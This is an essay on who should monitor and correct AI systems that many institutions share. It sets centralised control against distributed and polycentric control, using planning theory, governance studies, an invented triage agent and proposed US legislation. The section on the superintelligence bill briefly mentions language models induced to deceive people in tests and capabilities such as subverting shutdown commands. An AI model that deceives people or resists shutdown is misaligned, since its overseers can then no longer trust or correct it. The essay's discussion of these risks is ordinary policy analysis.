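# Centralised and Distributed Oversight of AI Systems That Affect Many Institutions

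## The problem of overseeing one AI system across many institutions

Software companies sell the same artificial intelligence (AI) system to many customers. A hospital, an insurer and a government office may all use one vendor's product, each for its own purposes and under its own regulator. Each institution can monitor the system only in its own work, but some of the system's effects arise only from interactions between institutions or from their combined actions. Most countries are still working out who should monitor such a system and who should have the power to change it or switch it off.

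Oversight of a deployed AI system means watching its behaviour and effects, judging them, and having them corrected or stopped. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) define oversight more narrowly as policy and governance work and review after the event, and use "control" for the operational measures that constrain a system before or during its use. On their account, oversight that aims to prevent harm always needs some control, because an alarm that flags an anomaly can't prevent harm unless somebody can intervene. The broader definition includes that intervention because a body can monitor a system well and still have no power to stop it.

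Two parties come up constantly. The developer builds the AI system. The deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work.

### How effects cross from one institution to another

The simplest way for one AI system to affect many institutions is for all of them to use it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, gives the example of HappyRobot, whose AI agents negotiate rates with carriers and handle bookings for freight operators including DHL, Ryder and Flexport. (An agent here is a program in which a large language model plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats the process.) The study reports no failure in these agents, but a fault in any part of the agent that these firms share would affect all of them at once, and each firm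 would see only its own bad bookings. Buying from a different vendor may not avoid the problem, because two vendors may build on the same underlying model.

Other effects appear only when systems interact. After petrol stations in Germany adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors, according to Assad and colleagues (cited by Reid and colleagues). The programs had no explicit channel for coordinating prices. The likely mechanism is tacit collusion, in which each program responds to its rivals' prices and settles on a strategy that avoids hard competition because it would not be profitable. An inspector who examined one station's software might well have found it working as its owner intended.

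Small local effects can also add up to a large one, even when no single institution's contribution is noticeable. In the Flash Crash of 2010, US stock markets temporarily lost roughly $1 trillion in value, and algorithmic trading was one suspected contributor. Many programs that react to the same signal in the same way can together move a market that none of them could move alone. The crash also involved interaction, because falling prices became a signal for further selling. Neither the petrol programs nor the trading programs used language models, so these episodes show that the mechanisms are real but are weak evidence of how often today's agents will trigger them.

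### An invented example: the claims-and-triage agent

The case that follows is invented, and so is every figure in it. It serves as the running example from here on.

One vendor sells a claims-and-triage agent to 200 hospitals, several insurers and a public benefits agency. In the hospitals, the agent reads referrals and patients' messages, ranks them by urgency and drafts payment claims. At the insurers, it checks incoming claims and proposes to pay, query or refuse them. At the benefits agency, it sorts applications for sickness support and flags those that seem to lack evidence. The vendor is the developer and its customers are the deployers, though the distinction is less clear if the vendor also runs the software on its own servers. Reid and colleagues treat a vendor and customer in that position as jointly deploying a single agent.

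Each party has a partial view. A hospital can find out what happened to its own patients, but not to those of other hospitals. An insurer sees claims from many hospitals but learns nothing about people no hospital treated. The benefits agency knows who applied. The vendor has technical logs from every site and can update all of them overnight, but it does not learn whether a patient the agent ranked as low priority later got worse.

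All the routes described above apply to this one product. If an update makes the agent underrate a certain pattern of chest pain, the same error appears in 200 hospitals on the same morning. The hospitals' copies might also come to favour wording that gets claims paid, and the insurers' copies might query more claims in response. A hospital that still writes its claims plainly may then have them refused because of exchanges between other hospitals and the insurers. Or the agent might send two more borderline patients a day from each hospital to specialist clinics that all the hospitals use. No hospital would notice two extra patients, but the clinics would receive 400 more people every day.

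### Centralised, distributed and polycentric control

Centralised control gives one body the authority to set rules, monitor, decide and enforce for all the affected institutions. Distributed control divides that authority among several bodies by sector, place or function. "Control" here refers to who holds the authority, so it is wider than the operational control that Manheim and Homewood mean.

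Polycentric governance is a form of distributed control in which independent centres of decision overlap and adjust to one another. This adjustment distinguishes it from other forms of distributed control. If a country assigned each region's hospitals to a separate inspector, and the inspectors never shared findings or responded to one another's rulings, control of the claims-and-triage agent would be distributed but not polycentric.

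Few real arrangements are fully centralised or fully distributed, and one arrangement can be centralised for one function and distributed for another. Reid and colleagues point to aviation. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems. It is routine because both countries work within a framework set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, while national controllers guide the aircraft. In the invented case, some centralisation exists before any government decides anything, because only the vendor can correct the agent at every site at once. The evidence that a triage decision harmed someone, however, is in 200 separate sets of medical records. A proposal to "centralise oversight" of that agent could mean a single rulebook, a single pool of incident reports, a single judge of what counts as an error, or a single off switch,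 and a person could sensibly favour one of these and oppose the rest. Whoever performs each function will have limited knowledge, attention, time and computing power, a condition known as bounded rationality.

### How far a deployer's own controls reach

Reid and colleagues sort deployments of AI agents into tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system. Under federated governance, several organisations place agents in a shared environment and accept common rules, which either they negotiate or a platform sets. In open environments, agents with no common framework interact over public infrastructure that nobody is in charge of.

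Each tier adds risks to those of the tier before it, while the deployer controls fewer of the means of dealing with them. The table shows a few ordinary tasks at each tier.

| Task | Singular | Federated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a fault | The organisation can log every agent and reconstruct the chain itself | Each participant keeps its own logs; joining them takes a shared identity system and a record that nobody can quietly alter | Many agents carry no verifiable identity, and no one can compel them to |
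| Testing | The organisation can test the whole system | Participants test together, or each one guesses at how the others' agents behave | The organisation tests its own agents against counterparts it assumes to be hostile |
| Stopping and undoing | The organisation can halt its agents and restore an earlier state | The framework can suspend agents; undoing a deal takes cooperation, a dispute procedure or a court | No operator can halt a failure that runs across platforms |

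The deployer loses its unilateral reach at the first step up. It still governs its own agents, but it cannot inspect its counterparts' agents. Even if it can see everything on its own side, its agents may take part in a harmful pattern that is visible only across organisations. Tacit collusion on price is especially difficult to address because the deployer profits from it. Reid and colleagues conclude that the shared agreement has to make the relevant safeguards mandatory, since the firms best placed to apply them have reason not to.

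Open environments also lack a shared framework. A deployer there can limit what its agent is able to do until little can go wrong, but this makes the agent much less useful. Or it can help build polycentric governance, which consists of voluntary standards, registries that tie each agent to a responsible person or firm, and records of past conduct. Much of this is still to be built. For instance, technical standards for agent credentials exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. It is also unsettled what legal protection an operator would have if it halted a shared service to contain a failure and interrupted other people's business.

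The invented agent occupies all the tiers at once. Inside one hospital, where a copy that ranks patients passes its notes to a copy that drafts claims, governance is singular, with the vendor as joint deployer. When a hospital's copy sends a claim to an insurer's copy, the two organisations are in a federated arrangement if a contract or the vendor's terms bind them both. When a patient's personal AI assistant writes to the hospital, the hospital's agent can assume nothing about that assistant, so the hospital is in the open tier. A hospital that built its system for human correspondents can end up there because of what its patients install on their phones. Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a higher tier by its own choice of deployment, but their own warning about customers who bring agents suggests that this is not always true.

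Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of Australian and other industry representatives in mid-2026. They report that few organisations deliberately connect agents to one another, and that most public-facing agents follow tight scripts. They draw several of the upper-tier failures they describe from simulations or hypothetical cases. The tiers are best read as an account of who could act if such failures occurred, not of how likely the failures are.

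### Who holds authority at present

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, working paper, August 2026) gives the best recent count of the public bodies involved. General-purpose AI means models that can perform many different tasks and on which other firms build products, as the vendor in the invented case might. The twenty jurisdictions include the European Union (EU), the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. None has a developer at the very front of the field, so they have to govern models built by companies elsewhere.

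The researchers worked from primary texts: statutes, regulations, guidance, national strategies and bills. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 they searched every jurisdiction with the same terms and split each qualifying text into provisions. They then coded the provisions under four headings: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibitions (with the means of detecting breaches), and reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded that as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction. The researchers found 101 legal and policy instruments with 382 provisions, 22% of which are in binding law.

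These texts name 144 bodies with some part in governing AI. Only 31 were created for that purpose. Another 84 already existed and later acquired a formal AI mandate, and 29 more perform functions related to AI without one. Close to four in five are therefore older than their AI work. Ministries and departments make up the largest group (53), followed by sectoral regulators (33). Schwab and colleagues class just nine bodies as dedicated AI regulators, and even that label is loose, because it covers institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models that companies choose to submit and has no statutory mandate. Five of the nine have no enforcement powers.

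These jurisdictions thus already have distributed control, which they mostly inherited. This makes sense in that a financial supervisor knows its banks, has a working channel to them and can expect an answer. But it can oversee only the firms on its register, and its reporting rules cover only the events they were written for. Firms may therefore have no duty to report an AI failure, however serious, if it involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction.

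The bodies with technical skill also mostly lack legal power. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The others can publish a dangerous flaw they discover, but they cannot require the developer to change anything. The EU has also centralised some incident reporting. Under a 2026 amendment to its AI Act, a defined class of providers reports serious incidents directly to the AI Office instead of through the member states, with the same deadlines as before.

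These figures have limits. The sample leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. It covers only rules aimed at general-purpose AI, so it omits much of the ordinary law on hospitals and insurers. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately and do not claim that they represent any wider group. They also coded powers as the texts state them, which can understate what a regulator can achieve. An expert they interviewed on Japan said that firms there take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and in the United Arab Emirates a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance note risks its licence.

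Schwab and colleagues identify another gap, which informal influence does less to fill. Every incident-reporting duty in the instruments they collected requires one actor to report on what it controls: a provider on its model, a deployer on its deployment, a public body on itself. No instrument creates a body to combine these reports across providers and sectors. The closest provision directs one supervisor to use voluntary reports to keep an overall picture of the AI that its own licensees develop and use. No instrument imposes a binding duty to report near misses, either. If the invented agent deferred its two extra patients a day at each of 200 hospitals in one of these jurisdictions, and none of the patients came to serious harm at first, no hospital would have to report anything under these rules, and no office would be responsible for noticing the 400 extra deferrals a day.

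## Limits on what any planner can know

An obvious remedy for the 400 unnoticed deferrals is an office that collects every report, works out how the agent's effects combine, and sets the rules for everyone who uses the agent. If that office compared every possible set of rules before choosing one, it would be doing comprehensive planning, which means setting goals and choosing one plan for the whole. Banfield (1959) explains in *Ends and Means in Planning* that the planner must list every possible course of action, identify all the consequences of each, and select the course whose consequences he prefers.

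In *The Science of 'Muddling Through'*, the political scientist Lindblom (1959) used an example to show how quickly a planner's work grows. An administrator has to make policy on inflation. To do so comprehensively, he would rank every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and calculate how much of each is worth how much of the others. He would then list every possible policy, including abolishing all markets and removing all public controls, and compare them using economic theory. Lindblom thought that real administrators instead pick one or two goals, such as level prices, and set most other values aside.

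An office that planned comprehensively for the claims-and-triage agent would have to weigh a late diagnosis against a wrongly refused claim and a wrongly flagged application for sickness support. It would also have to predict how the rules for hospitals, insurers and the benefits agency would interact.

### The size of the problem

Suppose 20 institutions use the agent, and each can adopt one of three rules for it: let it act alone, have staff check a sample of its decisions, or have staff approve every decision. If the institutions affect one another, how well a rule works at one hospital depends on the rules the others adopt, so the planner has to compare all 3^20 combinations of rules, or about 3.5 billion. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need more than 6,600 years without a break.

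Now suppose the 20 institutions fall into five groups of four and affect one another only within their group. The planner can then settle each group separately. Each group has 3^4 = 81 combinations, so there are 5 × 81 = 405 to examine, which the same reviewer could finish in under seven hours.

Herbert Simon gave a reason to hope for such savings in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system "nearly decomposable" when the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. His example was a building whose well-insulated rooms are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. Over a short period each room behaves almost independently, and over a longer one the other rooms affect it only through their general temperature. A planner of such a system can study each part closely and keep a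 few summary figures about the rest.

The shorter calculation is reliable only if the planner has drawn the groups correctly. Twenty institutions form 190 pairs, and only 30 of those pairs lie inside the five groups, so the calculation ignores the other 160. Suppose that each group's best plan, considered alone, sends ten extra patients a day to specialist clinics that all the groups share, and that the clinics have room for 30. Together the groups send 50. The planner would not see the overload in any of the 405 comparisons, because each covers only one group and the clinics can easily take ten patients. Capping each group at six would fix the plan, but the planner would first have to discover that the clinics connect the groups. If two groups interact in more complicated ways, a cap is not enough, and the planner has to treat them as one group of eight, with 6,561 combinations instead of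 162.

In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, Lindblom (1961) also argued that dividing a problem eases the limits on human reasoning without removing them. His example was the US federal budget, which then ran to $70 billion and 2,000 printed pages. Decisions that nobody can assign to a single part return to the people at the top. Subordinates sometimes mislead their superiors on purpose, and each subdivision develops its own goals. The best way to divide the problem also changes, because changing conditions create new dependencies. This last difficulty is especially awkward for an AI product. If the vendor added a feature that let the hospitals' copies exchange information about free beds, five nearly separate groups could become one overnight, and the regulators might still be treating them as separate.

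### Knowledge that stays local

Counting combinations assumes that the planner can find out what each one would do. Hayek (1945) challenged that assumption in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that the facts a plan depends on exist only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces that different people hold. He was writing against central economic planning, but his argument concerns knowledge in general.

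Hayek distinguished scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place." He accepted that a body of well-chosen experts may hold the best scientific knowledge. People on the spot have the second kind, such as knowing of an idle machine, a colleague's unused skill or a ship sailing half empty. A central board can't get this local knowledge from statistics, because compiling them means lumping together items that differ in place or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. In the invented case, a triage nurse may know that the low-priority queue is unsafe on Tuesdays because the only cardiologist is away, but a monthly error rate would not show this.

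This distinction supports central oversight of AI for some questions and local oversight for others. Whether an update has changed how the agent reads chest pain is close to a question of general rules. One laboratory can answer it by running the old and new versions on the same cases, and Hayek's argument gives no reason to repeat that test in 200 hospitals. His argument does apply to what happens after the agent has ranked a patient, because that depends on staffing, local habits and who lives nearby.

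Hayek also thought that local knowledge was not enough. The person on the spot needs to know how his decision fits into the wider system, and in an economy he learns this from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, though hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or a new use has appeared. In Hayek's account, the market works as a whole because people's limited fields of vision overlap enough for the relevant information to pass between them.

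Oversight of the triage agent has no such price. A hospital that sends two more borderline patients a day to a shared clinic pays nothing extra and receives no signal that the clinic is filling up. This is a spillover, an effect on others that the hospital has no reason to count. Anyone who uses Hayek to defend distributed oversight therefore has to say what will replace the price.

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, identified a limit that would remain even if information flowed perfectly. Under his law of requisite variety, set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the number of different responses a regulator can make limits its control over outcomes. Suppose a system can face D kinds of disturbance, the regulator has R responses, and any one response produces a different outcome for each disturbance. Then even the best regulator can't reduce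 the number of different outcomes below D/R. With 12 kinds of fault and three responses, at least four outcomes remain, though perhaps only one is acceptable. To hold the system to a single outcome, the regulator would need 12 responses and the ability to tell which fault had occurred.

A regulator with an off switch doesn't need a different response for each fault, because switching the system off gives the same outcome whatever the fault. But that outcome leaves 200 hospitals without their triage tool. A regulator who wants something better can add responses, for instance by letting each hospital adjust its own copy, or reduce the variety of faults, for instance by making every hospital use the same settings. Ashby's law is compatible with central control as long as the centre has enough different responses or can keep the system simple.

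### Disagreement about goals

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that public problems are often "wicked", meaning that they have no definitive formulation from which to calculate a solution and no point at which the planner can know that the work is finished. Solutions to such problems are better or worse rather than true or false, and every serious attempt changes the situation for the next one. Suppose the insurers' copies of the agent begin to refuse more claims. The cause could be a software fault, careless billing by hospitals or insurance contracts that pay too little. Each diagnosis calls for a different remedy, and the people affected will disagree about the diagnosis partly because they disagree about who should bear the cost.

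In *Deciding How to Respond*, Fourie (2025) draws a similar conclusion about AI regulation. He thinks structured deliberation suits its problems better than a purely technical procedure because they are complex, ambiguous and contested. He cites Griffin and Jacobs's analysis of just over 100 AI safety evaluations, whose preliminary finding was that no single evaluation can reliably measure a system's effect on society. For example, an evaluation can measure the accuracy of a model's statements without measuring whether public opinion has shifted.

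Voting doesn't supply the missing goals either. Lindblom observed in 1961 that a candidate may win despite an unpopular position on one issue, and that most budget choices never come up in a campaign. People also differ over what counts as a goal. Some want lower taxes for their own sake, and others want them as a way to full employment. Both groups can vote for the same tax cut, but their agreement might collapse if they first had to agree on its purpose. Similarly, a hospital and an insurer could both support requiring a person to read every claim before the agent refuses it, the hospital to protect its income and the insurer to avoid lawsuits.

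### Choosing with less knowledge

Simon's answer to these limits was to stop looking for the best option. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he described a decision-maker who examines options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough, a procedure he soon afterwards named "satisficing". The decision-maker raises the standard for "good enough" when satisfactory options prove easy to find and lowers it when they prove scarce. A person selling a house satisfices when she sets a price she will accept and takes the first offer that reaches it. An overseer of the triage agent could satisfice by requiring that it rank no more than one emergency in 1,000 as routine, then adopting the first set of rules that achieved this, without having to find out whether better rules exist.

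Lindblom proposed that administrators start from the policy already in force, compare it with a few slightly different alternatives, choose one, observe the results and compare again. He called this the "branch" method, or successive limited comparisons, and called comprehensive planning the "root" method. *Muddling Through*, a page of University of Utah course notes, reproduces his five-point contrast between the two methods, which the table puts in simpler words.

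| | Root method | Branch method |
|---|---|---|
| Values | The planner settles them first, then analyses policies | The planner chooses values and policies together |
| Ends and means | The planner isolates the ends, then looks for means | The two are often impossible to separate |
| Test of a good policy | It is the best means to the agreed ends | Analysts agree on it, perhaps for different reasons |
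| Scope | Every important factor | Leaves out important outcomes, options and values |
| Theory | Heavy reliance | Repeated comparison replaces much of it |

The fourth row is a surprising concession from a defender of the method. *Assessing incrementalism* reports Lindblom's reply that every important value has a "watchdog", a group or agency that will object when a policy neglects it. Through mutual adjustment, in which each body responds to the others without a common superior, a society can take more values into account than any single analyst would.

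### Inertia and the case for a wider search

Yehezkel Dror, a political scientist, objected in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964) that Lindblom had given officials an excuse to leave things as they are. He argued that small steps from existing policy make sense only if that policy already works tolerably well and both the problem and the means of dealing with it stay much the same. These conditions are hard to meet in AI oversight because a vendor can replace the model inside its product, so last year's results may be of little help in predicting this year's risks.

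Rittel and Webber also worried that a small improvement can make a larger one harder. In their example, computerising an office procedure lowers its cost but also entrenches the existing way of working. A hospital that keeps tuning the triage agent to its present referral system may later find that system too expensive to change.

Lindblom returned to the dispute in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979). He argued that small steps need not mean slow change, because a quick series of them can go further than a major reform, which comes rarely and provokes more resistance. For example, an overseer who cut the number of decisions the agent makes unsupervised by 5% every month would remove 46% of them in a year. This answers the complaint about speed, but it does not show that anybody will consider a different direction.

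According to *Lindblom's lament*, by 1990 Lindblom was troubled that people were considering a narrower range of options than even his own theory would predict. He blamed concentrated media ownership, indoctrination, state monopolies of information and social inequality rather than incrementalism. If he was right, a comprehensive planner in the same society would probably start from the same narrow range.

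In *Mixed-Scanning: A "Third" Approach to Decision-Making* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni sought a middle course. He imagined a weather satellite with two cameras, one covering the whole sky in little detail and the other closely examining areas where the first had found something. A regulator applying this to the agent would track a few simple measures across all 200 hospitals and send investigators wherever one of the measures changed. Etzioni also separated fundamental decisions from the small ones that follow within them. Whether any software should sort applications for sickness support is a fundamental decision, and a regulator who only adjusts the software's settings will never make it. His scheme is easier to put into practice than either pure method, but somebody with limited knowledge still has to decide what the wide camera records.

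Local overseers also have limits, which defenders of distributed control rarely mention. A hospital's compliance officer may have one afternoon a week to oversee the agent and no way to test the model. Giving the job to 200 such officers adds local knowledge but doesn't make any of them an expert, and they may all miss the same thing. Lindblom observed that budget officials sometimes agreed because they had all overlooked the issues that would have divided them. Bounded rationality is therefore a reason not to give any body, central or local, a task it doesn't know enough to do, but it doesn't by itself settle which body should do which task.

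Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, judges that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning has grown stronger since 1959, because research has confirmed both the limits of individual reasoning and the effect of conflicting preferences on policy. The approach Lindblom recommended instead has almost disappeared as a complete strategy, although many applied fields use its individual rules of thumb.

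### Officials planning for AI in North Carolina

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, studied officials who faced these limits while writing AI policy. The title uses the economist Amartya Sen's terms for formal rules and institutions (niti) and for what they actually deliver to people (nyaya). The researchers interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, which advises the state. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes, and five took place before the Council published its AI roadmap in July 2026 and four afterwards. They also analysed 49 documents, 31 about North Carolina and one report from each of 18 other states. For the instruments that govern North Carolina's own AI systems, they recorded whether each was in force and whether it gave affected people a right or only gave an agency a duty.

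The researchers added bounded rationality to their original design after the first interviews, in which members described deciding with whatever knowledge, staff and time they had. One member said that, at present, "nobody really knows how to do" forecasts of where AI would disrupt jobs. The same member explained the plan's short horizon: "We're not putting out a 10-year roadmap for AI." The researchers also heard doubts about a proposal to make operators disclose how many tokens (units of text) their models process, because the number would reveal little about environmental harm unless the source of the electricity was also known.

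Staffing came up repeatedly. One member described the people who would carry out the plans as overwhelmed, and said that the pace of some commitments reflected the staff available. Under the roadmap, the state is expected to "realign its existing funding". The Council coped in ways that Simon and Lindblom described, dividing its work among four subcommittees, while members looked to other states for something to copy. One member expected existing agencies to make most of the detailed rules. Vermont's task force recorded that it had too little time to determine which AI applications agencies should use.

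The main finding is that North Carolina put ways to monitor its agencies' AI systems in place before ways to challenge and correct them, a pattern Gaikwad and colleagues call "visibility-first governance". The state already requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI systems and to monitor and audit them. Agencies must also notify people whom a system may affect, but the document that imposes this duty states that it creates no enforceable right. The roadmap recommends a public feedback mechanism by December 2026 and agency staff to handle complaints by December 2027, but neither recommendation is binding. Someone refused public assistance can still use the ordinary appeal, through a county hearing, a state hearing and then the courts, but they have little reason to raise the role of AI if they don't know it played one.

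Limited capacity explains only some of this. The governor can order inventories without the legislature, but creating a right to sue requires legislation, and two bills with enforcement provisions remain in committee. An existing office can also take on an inventory, while a complaints process needs new staff and legal standing. The researchers also allow for less innocent explanations, including industry influence. One member said companies were "begging for guardrails", and another warned the large model providers have "enormous influence".

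This finding raises a difficulty for Lindblom's method of incremental correction, which assumes that officials learn what their last step did. In North Carolina, the people affected have few ways to tell them. One member heard more from vendors than from constituents, and another said that the discussions had not included community voices, activists or young people. The watchdog that Lindblom relied on may be missing for the groups that an AI system harms. Gaikwad and colleagues therefore treat incremental revision as depending on recourse, because recourse determines whose experience shapes the next step.

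Nine interviews from one council are a narrow base. The researchers spoke to different people before and after the roadmap, so they can't show that anyone changed their mind, and they interviewed no residents. A single report from each of the other states can't show what else those states have enacted. Where the study reports no right to challenge a decision, the researchers mean only that they found none in their documents as of 8 September 2026, before most of the roadmap's deadlines.

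### Whether AI loosens the limits

Simon, Hayek and Lindblom began this work when computing was scarce, and part of the problem they described has since become easy to solve. An ordinary computer can score 3.5 billion combinations in minutes or less if the scoring formula is simple. With 200 hospitals and three options each, there are about 10^95 combinations, too many for any machine to list, but optimisation software can often find a good answer by exploiting the structure of the problem. Bendor notes that practitioners now often combine Lindblom's rules of thumb with such optimisation.

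Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig go further in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), arguing that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn know-how that used to stay in workers' heads into data that others can store and move, and it lets a central office process far more information than before. Both changes favour more centralised decisions. A regulator of the triage agent could have a language model read the free-text notes from all 200 hospitals every night. That would answer part of Hayek's complaint about statistics, because free text preserves many of the details that categories leave out. If nurses had written down the problem with Tuesdays, the model might find it.

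The North Carolina study includes a small trial of this kind of reading. Its researchers had GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, label the themes in all 49 documents, which took one day and made the written record much faster to search. Two researchers checked the labels on random samples of ten documents each, and the model matched their yes-or-no judgements 97% of the time. The team still relied on human reading for every claim about which instruments were legally binding. They learned about the officials' limited knowledge and staff mainly from the interviews, because governance documents rarely record such things.

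Regulators could require hospitals to record more, but staff who know that a supervisor's software will read their notes may write with the supervisor in mind, much as Lindblom's subordinates shaped what they passed upwards. If the hospitals' own agents draft the notes, those agents may come to favour wording that attracts no attention. Nor can more records show how hospitals will respond to a rule that nobody has tried, because that knowledge doesn't exist yet. Hayek also held that local knowledge matters more when conditions change faster. AI tools that speed up the supervisor's reading can also speed up the vendor's development, so the supervisor may have to relearn the product more often.

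Cheaper computation helps least with conflicts over values. A model might estimate that a more cautious setting would catch six more emergencies a year and send 400 more people to specialists they don't need. It could also search for rules that hospitals, insurers and patients would each accept for their own reasons, which would help a planner following Lindblom's approach. But the model can't establish how many needless referrals one missed emergency is worth. If somebody programs a ratio into the software, that person has made the decision, and it won't settle the disagreement among hospitals, insurers and patients.

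## Proposals for comprehensive central control

There is a case for having a public body decide how many needless referrals are acceptable to avoid one missed emergency. Otherwise the vendor decides when it chooses the agent's default settings. The fullest form of centralised control would give one regulator the power to write a single rulebook, approve each system before deployment, monitor it in use, and order changes or withdrawal. Most actual proposals include only some of these powers, for some systems. It is still worth examining all four, because each requires different information.

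### Four powers over one agent

For the claims-and-triage agent, the rulebook might include the satisficing example's error limit of one emergency in 1,000 ranked as routine. To choose that figure sensibly, the regulator needs to know how often nurses make the same mistake without the agent and how many extra referrals a stricter limit would cause. It also needs a definition of "emergency" that all 200 hospitals apply the same way. If one hospital counts only patients who went to intensive care and another counts everyone it admitted, the same limit means different things in each.

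Before approving the agent, the regulator has to test it against the limit. An agent that gets exactly one in 1,000 emergencies wrong has a 0.999^n chance of making no mistakes in a test of n emergencies. That chance falls to 5% only when n reaches about 3,000. The regulator therefore needs some 3,000 past emergencies, each with a reliable record of what was wrong with the patient, and more if the agent makes even one mistake. The vendor can supply the test software, but hospitals have to supply the cases.

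A large test can still miss a local failure. Suppose the agent never errs in 190 hospitals, but in the other ten, where many patients describe their symptoms through an interpreter, it ranks one emergency in 100 as routine. If every hospital sees the same number of emergencies, the overall error rate is one in 2,000. That is half the permitted limit, so the regulator would approve the agent. The regulator would find the problem only if it already suspected that interpreters matter and tested those cases separately, which would take roughly 3,000 more cases.

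With daily intake figures from the specialist clinics, a central regulator could see the 400 extra patients that no single hospital notices. But the clinics don't use the agent, so the regulator would have to think of asking them. To trace the increase to the agent's decisions, it would also have to link the vendor's logs with hospital and clinic records, patient by patient. People may not accept a central store of such records. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, recall that a 1965 US government proposal to merge federal records into one database was abandoned after lawmakers and experts warned about privacy. The regulator could collect daily totals instead, but these would show only that the clinics were filling up.

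The vendor can make changes quickly once the regulator knows what to order, because it can update every copy overnight. To withdraw the agent responsibly, the regulator needs a list of its users and some assurance that they can manage without it. To have the agent repaired, the regulator also needs a diagnosis, and must then check that the correction doesn't introduce a new error. A regulator with little information will therefore find it easier to ban a product than to have it repaired.

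### Bills for a US Department of AI

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, comes closest to comprehensive central control, though only for a narrow class of systems. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, defined as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems whose training took 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has hired its staff and written its rules. After that, firms would need a charter from the department to develop or sell such systems.

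An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach the threshold in about 12 days. The department could apply this test using one number from the developer's records, without knowing how customers use the system. Because that number does not measure use, it is a poor guide to what happens in a hospital. If the vendor's model fell below the threshold, the agent could misrank patients at 200 hospitals without coming under these rules.

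Firms would have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "precursor" characteristics, which include the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign the department should watch for, which is much weaker than a ban. Researchers have already induced ordinary language models to deceive people in tests, so a department that read the ban strictly could end up prohibiting products that millions of people use.

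*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary released by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, sets out the department's continuing powers. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. These are strong powers of monitoring and correction, but they concern what a model is able to do. The summary doesn't mention reports from hospitals, insurers or other deployers, which would provide evidence of misranked patients and wrongly refused claims.

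The sponsors' summary of the bill defines superintelligence more broadly than their press release does. The summary covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The press release introducing the bill, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Under the summary's definition, a regulator could plausibly class some models already on sale as superintelligent. With a single national rulebook, the choice between two such definitions can make a whole class of products illegal for everyone at once.

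The pause also shifts the burden of government delay from the public to developers. Without a pause, products stay on the market while a regulator takes years to write its rules, and the public bears the risk. Under this bill, developers would have to wait while the department hired staff and drafted rules, which would give them a reason to want the department to function. Congress and the president control the department's budget and appointments, so they could prolong the pause without voting to extend it.

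The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill at its introduction as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies had endorsed it. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* reports that Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, but the two versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to introduce them again in 2027. Landes adds that the ban needs a definition that can survive a constitutional challenge, and that a pause in one country may only hand the lead to its rivals. To address the second problem, the sponsors would make it official US policy to pursue international agreements, backed by export controls.

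Other bills would centralise control in different places. The *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), introduced in the House in June, would also create a new department. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill whose text appears on Congress.wiki, would use an existing department, giving the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for advanced systems. It would impose fines of at least $1 million a day on anyone who deployed such a system without complying. *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, from Representative Trahan's office, describes a more modest draft that would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a formal legal basis inside the Commerce Department. The draft also defines "independent verification organizations", which suggests that outside bodies would do some of the checking.

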